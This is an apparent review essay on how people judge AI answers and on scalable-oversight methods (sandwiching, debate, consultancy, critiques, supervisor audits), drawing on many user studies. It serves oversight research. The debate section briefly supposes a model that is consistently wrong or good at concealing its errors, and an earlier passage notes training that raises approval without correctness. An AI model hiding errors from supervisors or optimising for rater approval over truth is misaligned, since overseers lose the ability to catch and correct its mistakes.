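Health advice is also hard to judge by results because many minor complaints clear up by themselves. Suppose 90% of people with a certain rash recover within two weeks if they follow good advice, and 80% recover if they follow bad advice. Someone who thinks the advice equally likely to be good or bad, and then recovers, should raise the chance that it was good only from 50% to 53% (90 ÷ 170). If correct code runs without an error 95% of the time and faulty code 20% of the time, one successful run raises the chance that the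 code is correct from 50% to 83% (95 ÷ 115). These rates are invented, but they show why a user might learn less about an assistant from a recovery than from a successful run of a program.

Users never get feedback on many answers about history, politics or personal relationships. A reader who accepts a wrong date for a treaty may never have a reason to look it up, and nobody can find out how a friendship would have gone if they had apologised. Jones and colleagues suspect that the kind of prompt, unambiguous feedback they provided is rare in everyday use.

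Users may fill these gaps with what they learned on other tasks. Someone who has watched an assistant write working code all week may assume that its account of a medieval war is equally sound. That assumption is risky because assistants can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems easier. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often failed to predict an AI system's performance on one task from an example of another.

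## Whether explanations help people tell right from wrong

Users rarely learn whether an answer was correct, so they mostly have to judge it by what the assistant includes with it, such as an explanation, links to sources, or a statement of how sure it is. Any of these might help users tell right answers from wrong ones, or might only make them accept more or fewer answers, regardless of whether the answers are right.

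Suppose people who see only an assistant's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Two hypothetical aids change those rates as follows.

| | Aid that only persuades | Aid that informs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65% | 35% |

A study that used only right answers would find the two aids equally good, since each raises acceptance by 15 points. But the first aid also raises acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points, so the gap between the two rates stays at 10 points. The second widens it to 40. In the notation of the first explanation, this gap is d − f, the share of wrong answers that people doubt minus the share of right answers that they doubt. When half of the answers are wrong, the share that people judge correctly is

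50% + (d − f) ÷ 2

This comes to 55% with the first aid, the same as with no aid at all, and 70% with the second.

### Arguments for an answer and against it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who could follow them but usually could not check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had solved four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

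There were five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text it had produced before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. For the fourth group, another model wrote an explanation of why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the fifth, that model gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

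| What people saw | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 61% | 54% | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75% | 57% | 44% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 76% | 53% | 42% |
| Arguments on both sides | 60.4% | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The figures for wrong answers are calculated from two others in the paper. Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of all answers that people judged correct is the average of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Doubling that share and subtracting the rate for right answers (the recall) gives the rate for wrong ones. For the answer alone, this is 2 × 57.3 − 60.9, or about 54%. Palod and colleagues also report these rates directly, and their figures differ from the calculated ones by at most 1.4 points.

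People were equally accurate with the full trace and with the two-sided arguments, but they made a different mix of errors. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Those who saw both sides accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. The two-sided arguments did better if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

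Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results are less clear-cut. If the trace had only persuaded people, they should have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, but acceptance of wrong answers did not rise. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust" (the share of accepted answers that were wrong), but that share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation.

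The groups are too small to show whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Even if all 200 judgements in each group were independent, the rise from 53.8% to 60.4% would be compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 16. A study would need about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 6.6 points.

It is also unclear who benefits from two-sided arguments. Among people who said they knew the solution to a problem immediately, 80% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 62% with arguments on both sides. The difference may be due to chance, since few judgements fell into this category, but it has a plausible explanation. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed slips that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but included none from the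 actual solution. A careful reader could find that reassuring, while a less confident one might start to doubt a correct answer.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They said that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, even though a different model had written those explanations afterwards. They said the same of R1's own traces 57% of the time. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

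### Sources and contradictions

Unlike an explanation, a link lets readers check the answer against a page that the assistant did not write. In August 2024, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested both by giving 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). An assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave Theta's answer as their own.

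| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

With no aid, people followed wrong answers 11 points more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers were often what participants already believed. When links were added, people followed right answers 5 points more often than wrong ones, a statistically significant change. Adding an explanation to the links mostly made answers more persuasive whether they were right or wrong, raising acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and of wrong ones by about 9.

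Of the 308 people shown links, 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked. Most of those who clicked still got the wrong answer, even though all the links were real and relevant.

Real assistants often supply worse links, and readers who never open them can't tell. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to US adults in an experiment with 4,927 people. Reference links raised trust in the results, even when the links were broken or invented, and by just as much. A link can therefore help someone who opens it tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can make someone who treats it as a sign of quality worse at this if wrong answers carry links as often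 as right ones do.

Better discrimination doesn't always produce more correct answers either. If people followed Theta's answers at the rates in the table, but Theta was wrong only 10% of the time, they would be right on 72% of questions with explanations alone and 69% with links alone. Explanations do better here because they lead people to accept more answers, and nine in ten of those answers are right. But people would also accept 83% of the wrong answers with explanations, compared with 68% with links. Which aid is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

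An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

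That is a useful drop, but most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a harmless one. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if explanations for right answers contain fewer contradictions, which seems likely but depends on the assistant.

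### Statements of doubt

Doubtful wording lowered people's belief in answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and it also has a large effect on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Small differences in wording also mattered. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's".

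An assistant's expressions of doubt can help people spot errors only if they are more common in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If it expresses doubt about 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, then 40% of the doubtful answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the rest. Readers can then find most of the errors by checking only the 150 doubtful answers. If it instead expresses doubt about 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones, 10% of the doubtful answers are wrong, the same as the rest. Readers who take the doubt seriously then become warier but no better at spotting errors.

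In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), each of 5,151 US participants saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. In most groups, the answer also carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right, so they carried no information about its accuracy.

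Participants who saw a sign of high or low confidence rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. That difference is tiny, considering that one wrong answer gave a maximum dose about three times the correct one. High-confidence answers also averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so the signs shifted ratings as much as correctness did. The signs had about the same effect on right and wrong answers.

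This experiment's design could not show whether an accurate label helps. But if the two effects add up, putting high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one would have doubled the difference to about 0.3 points, and reversing the labels would have eliminated the difference. Even the doubled difference is small, perhaps because people looking at a screenshot with nothing to decide give a label little attention.

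Li and Aral found that colour-highlighting text to show the model's confidence reduced people's trust and their willingness to share the information, whether the confidence shown was high or low.

### Numbers and shading

More detail about a model's uncertainty might help people locate an error. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with four groups of 48 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, and four of the AI's answers were wrong. The first group saw no uncertainty information, the second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and the fourth saw individual words shaded by the model's uncertainty when generating them. Everyone could open links or search the web.

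None of the displays improved accuracy. People answered 66% of the questions correctly with no display, 65% with the shaded words, 65% with the diagram and 62% with the single score, and the differences were not significant. Shading raised agreement with the model's right answers from 83% to 89% and with its wrong answers from 52% to 57%. The shading seems to have worked like the persuasive aid in the imaginary example, although it was meant to show where the model might be mistaken.

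The diagram also led people to check less themselves. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often. The diagram did not mark errors accurately enough to make up for the lost checking. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test the scores that current methods produce, so they did not select them for quality. They note that such scores are often too high even for wrong answers.

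This result is less encouraging than an earlier one they cite, in which the words "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, and did so better than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. Differences in the questions, the models or the way doubt was expressed may explain why the results differ, so the newer one doesn't show that expressing doubt in plain words never helps.

Even an accurate percentage can mislead if readers don't know what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users, some of whom took "85%" to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right, or that 85% came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified". That person would skip checks that someone reading the figure as a probability would still make.

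### Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

Models tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with four options each. They presented each option in turn, in the same words, as either the model's own earlier reply or the user's answer, and measured the model's confidence that it was correct.

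The model's confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers presented as its own, depending on how the researchers measured it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers presented as the model's own, the average total ranged from 198% to 315%.

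A user who took these numbers at face value would do worse than one who ignored them. A standard measure of such errors is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Saying 25% for every option would score

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.19

When the researchers asked for percentages in the usual chat format, the six models scored between 0.25 and 0.70, and a constant answer of 25% would have scored better than any of them.

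A model that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers is a worse problem than one that always exaggerates its confidence by the same amount, because readers could learn to allow for a constant exaggeration, much as they did in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence in right and wrong options overlapped heavily, and describe confidence as "largely independent of accuracy". The older models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are more encouraging, since their internal probabilities separated right from wrong fairly well.

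The simplest remedy is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it, then ask how likely the answer is to be right. This reduced the calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points on the main test. The researchers did not separately measure how well the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the gain may come only from lower confidence in every answer. The result is another reason for users not to put much weight on a chatbot's reply when they ask if it is sure, because the chatbot is then assessing its own answer.

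### How the aids compare

Three experiments measured how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones, so their results can be roughly compared. The table shows how many percentage points each aid added to this gap.

| Aid | Experiment | Change in the gap | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Kim and colleagues | +16 | Yes |
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | +6 | No |
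| Full reasoning trace | Palod and colleagues | +16 | No |
| Arguments on both sides | Palod and colleagues | +14 | No |
| One-sided explanation | Palod and colleagues | +11 | No |
| Shaded words | Villavicencio and colleagues | 0 | No |
| Single uncertainty score | Villavicencio and colleagues | −10 | No |

The evidence is strongest for links, but it comes from one experiment with twelve questions and unusually good sources. Traces and two-sided arguments look about as promising, but with 25 people per group, the true effect of either could be zero. Ordinary explanations made people more likely to accept answers in both experiments that tested them, but they may also have helped people slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones.

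How well uncertainty displays work depends more on the model than on the reader. Readers clearly respond to stated doubt, so a display could help them tell right answers from wrong ones if the model's stated confidence were higher for the right ones. Most displays tested so far used confidence that was unreliable or that researchers had assigned without regard to accuracy, so their failure is weak evidence against a display built on better estimates.

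## Non-experts supervising AI

Companies pay people to rate AI answers, then use the ratings to train models and help decide which to release. If a rater believes a false answer, the rating can help produce a model that gives many more answers like it, whereas a user who believes the same answer may act on it only once.

Raters give higher scores to answers that look right to them. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of online workers scored the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group marked the faults in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because finding an error takes more work than noticing a refusal.

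Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in an authoritative or a cautious tone, then compared workers' ratings with their own careful checks of 300 examples. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in the authoritative texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in texts in the models' usual tone, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, whereas the workers thought the cautious texts contained more. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts may be biased, and the models are long out of date. Training a model on such ratings can raise people's approval of its answers without making the answers more correct.

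### Testing supervision on non-experts

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. These methods are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, but the experts can still count their mistakes.

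Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version that used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered four-option exam questions, or questions about a short story they had only five minutes to read. They could ask an AI assistant anything they liked, and knew it made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
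|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined answers of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. Participants reported that it helped to ask about each option separately, restart the conversation to see whether the answer changed, and ask for quotations they could look up in the story.

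The experiment was small and somewhat easier than real supervision. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the model without its help, which left four people per task. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which a supervisor of a more capable system would not have. Even so, participants could be badly overconfident. When their combined answer to an exam question had the maximum possible confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

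### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People could have achieved these results without judging the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly, both in the original experiment and in a repeat of it. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

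A rough calculation shows that taking the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own could explain the participants' score of 75.4%. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Alone, they score about 57% (43 + 57 ÷ 4). If they take the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they score about 75.5% (43 + 0.57 × 57).

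The same calculation for the story questions predicts 72%, below the actual 77%, so people probably did something more useful there, such as checking quotations. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on that task. The link between longer conversations and wrong answers on the exam questions doesn't prove that people simply deferred, because hard questions may cause both.

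If deferring does explain the gain, it will shrink as models improve. Let h be the share of questions that a person knows and m the model's accuracy, and assume that the model does equally well on questions the person knows and doesn't know. The pair's accuracy is h + (1 − h)·m, which exceeds the model's by

h·(1 − m)

With h at 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time and 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. There is no gain if the model already correctly answers every question the person can.

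### Overruling a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-option questions each on subjects they would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

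Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always giving the model's original answer. That answer was wrong on 192 questions, one per person, and participants corrected 72 of these errors. Their overall score of 71% implies that they got about 103 of the other 576 questions wrong, although the model's original answers to these were right.

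In the notation of the first explanation, participants doubted about 38% of wrong answers (d) and 18% of right ones (f). On two-option questions, where rejecting one answer means giving the other, overruling a model raises accuracy only if

U·d > (1 − U)·f, or d ÷ f > (1 − U) ÷ U

where U is the model's error rate. For a model that is wrong 25% of the time, people must doubt wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones. These participants doubted them about twice as often. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed nine, and at 2% it would have to exceed 49. People who can still spot many errors may therefore make a very good model's results worse by overruling it.

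Such people can still be useful as supervisors, because some mistakes do more harm than others. By the counts above, participants would have done better than if they had accepted every answer, provided that accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (103 ÷ 72). Doubting a right answer does even less harm when the supervisor can send it for a second opinion.

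Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before their conversation. This had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. Participants who read the arguments were right more often on the questions where the model's original answer was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. They did not find that the arguments made people less accurate where the model was right, though participants who read them gave somewhat less accurate probabilities overall.

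In 20 of the 72 corrections, supervision contributed little because the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had answered wrongly beforehand. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. Those 40 are the best evidence that non-experts can supervise by questioning, but the method depends on the model contradicting itself and would fail if the model were consistently wrong or good at concealing its errors.

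### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in that study had no outside sources and spent only about seven minutes on each question. Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time in a second study. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on much the same subjects, over several weeks. The freelancers estimated the chance that each answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

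Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the guidance suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. The guidance didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. The guidance may have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

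On average, research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones they were supposed to catch. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them tell the two apart. But confidence in wrong answers rose even in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which includes selective exposure and the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief. A wrong answer can still contain many true claims. Suppose an AI's legal argument cites three real rules but misapplies one. A person who looks them up and finds that all three exist may feel surer of the conclusion. But finding them is evidence for the conclusion only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to cite real rules.

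The study can't show how much of the increase came from seeing GPT-4's answer first. Some sources may have been misleading, in which case people without an AI answer would have made the same mistakes. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Because this group was small and not randomly assigned, its results can't show whether seeing the AI's answer holds good researchers back.

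Real supervisors often know or can guess the AI's answer. If this biases their research, a method that works when they start with an open mind may fail in practice.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge can question it. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign the consultant its side, so it argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

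*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy, using 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, who could cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Judges rated each claim as true or false in the first study and chose between two statements in the second, so guessing would score 50% in both.

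| Study | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Weighted group vote on a debate | 46% | 65% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after consultancy. The advantage was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues write that the sceptics' gain could be due to chance, but they call it significant in a figure caption. Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by protecting their correct beliefs. These judges changed a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

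The second study's rise from 41% to 58% is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general subject, and the debate group happened to start well below chance. If everyone in that group had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The consultancy group started at 51%, so tossing a coin would not have raised its accuracy.

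The final figures are also modest. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the final 9-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between 58% and a coin toss. Including the judges who read a debate before discussing it with other people raises the accuracy to 61%, which is more clearly above chance but still means that judges got nearly four in ten questions wrong after hearing both sides.

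The judges' confidence was informative, though. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges. An organisation with access to better judges could accept the confident verdicts and send the remaining cases to those judges.

### Several judges

Group voting gave the best results in the study by Carro and colleagues. After a debate, a simple vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by the judges' confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues calculated these figures from judgements they had already collected, and the figures count group decisions instead of individual ones. Discussing a debate with others did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

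The gain from voting is about what simple probability predicts. If three judges are each right with probability r and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3r² − 2r³

A majority vote of three independent judges is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. If most raters find the same confidently stated falsehood convincing, adding more raters makes a wrong verdict more likely. Voting therefore helps correct mistakes scattered among raters, but not mistakes that most of them share.

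Weaker AI models are not a reliable replacement for the human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Consultancy works much worse when the consultant is assigned a side than when a good model gives its own answer. In the COVID-19 study, the consultant was right only 49% of the time. The detailed results imply that judges gave the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. The GPT-3.5 study by Recchia and colleagues found similar figures, 82% and 38%, though the subjects and models were different.

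Suppose judges responded in the same way to a consultant that chose its own side and was right with probability m. Their accuracy would be

0.37·(1 − m) + 0.84·m

Judges' projected accuracy with a consultant passes debate's 70% when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would score about 79%, but they would score 90% if they accepted everything it said. The projection is rough, because a model's sincere mistakes may be more convincing than arguments it is told to make. But it shows that outperforming a consultant assigned a side to argue is weak evidence that debate improves on how people already use AI.

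The harder comparison is with open consultancy, in which an AI model argues for its own answer. When Recchia and colleagues published their studies in 2025, they knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with weaker AI models as judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a second model, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better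 than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. If people behave similarly, a critic will help them only when it knows more than they do and they can verify its objections.

### Critiques and evidence

Elasky and colleagues found that their AI judges got nearly all the benefit of a multi-round debate from a single critique. This is encouraging for a simpler method, in which an AI system lists possible flaws and a person decides which are real. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *FindTheFlaws* that people in a 2022 study by Saunders and others found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written critiques. Summaries are comparatively easy to check against the original text, so the gain might be smaller on legal or medical work.

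Critiques can also describe flaws that don't exist. A critique that persuades a supervisor to reject more answers, both right and wrong, raises both d and f, just as a general warning might. One way to test whether a critique helped is to ask the supervisor where the error is, because a supervisor is much less likely to guess the faulty step than to reject a wrong solution by luck. *FindTheFlaws* provides material for this test, including long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban in which experts have marked the mistakes.

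It may be safer to give supervisors evidence and let them reach their own verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI fact-checker that Google DeepMind researchers built and tested on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 88% of them correctly, compared with 75% for individual online workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several workers was right 71% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89%.

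Jain and colleagues then gave workers nine forms of AI help with the sentences that were hard for the AI. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69% to 73%. When the AI's own verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, people with the evidence were right 64% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Showing people the AI's argument for each verdict, much like a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

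The result for evidence is promising but uncertain. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of help to raise overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023), but with nine forms tested, one modest success could be luck. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer helped, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate, so help that suits beginners may hinder people with practice.

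### Choosing supervisors and checking their work

The four explanations suggest different ways to choose and check supervisors. An organisation can do both by mixing expert-graded answers with ordinary ones, without telling the supervisors which are which.

If supervisors miss errors because they don't know the subject, the organisation should choose people who do and measure how many planted errors they catch. The planted errors must be as subtle as the model's real ones, because an easy check can identify careless raters but not those who lack knowledge. Hosking and colleagues included an easy check in which one of the two texts was a reply to a different request. Workers rated it lower than the proper reply over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention, yet workers in the same project undercounted factual errors. They also marked the misplaced replies as less factual, although answering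 the wrong question doesn't make a reply false.

Planted answers should include correct ones, because a supervisor who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Organisations also need many planted errors, since twenty are enough to identify a very poor supervisor but too few to rank several decent ones. A supervisor who catches 12 of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between about 50% and 69%.

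Knowledge alone won't solve the problem if supervisors believe answers because they are fluent. The organisation could test for this by comparing how often supervisors approve plain and polished versions of its planted answers, as described earlier. If polish raises approval among nearly all supervisors, taking a vote or enlarging the team won't correct the bias. Showing supervisors evidence without the AI's polished reasoning might help, as it did at first for the fact-checkers.

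Supervisors who choose which answers to check will probably pick the ones that seem odd, so a random sample is more representative. Directing them to the answers where the AI is least confident finds errors efficiently but misses many. In the Google DeepMind study, the 280 least confident verdicts made up 15% of the total and contained about 111 of the AI's 236 mistakes. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among the verdicts that the system accepted without human review. An organisation could check most of the doubtful answers and a small random sample of the confident ones, then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

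The freelancers' research suggests that even careful checking can reinforce an error, so supervisors could record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. They could also look for evidence against the answer as well as for it. Telling them afterwards how they did on the planted answers would give them feedback they rarely get in ordinary use, though they might then trust a good record too much.

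If audits are harder than everyday use, a supervisor's score also depends on which questions the organisation plants. Someone who catches 90% of errors in routine answers may catch far fewer in answers about drug doses, and a test made only of hard cases would understate how well they do on ordinary work. The planted answers should therefore match the mix of questions in everyday use, with a separate, larger set for rare questions where a mistake would be serious. A test with too many wrong answers also makes supervisors more suspicious, so it may overstate how many errors they would catch on an ordinary day.
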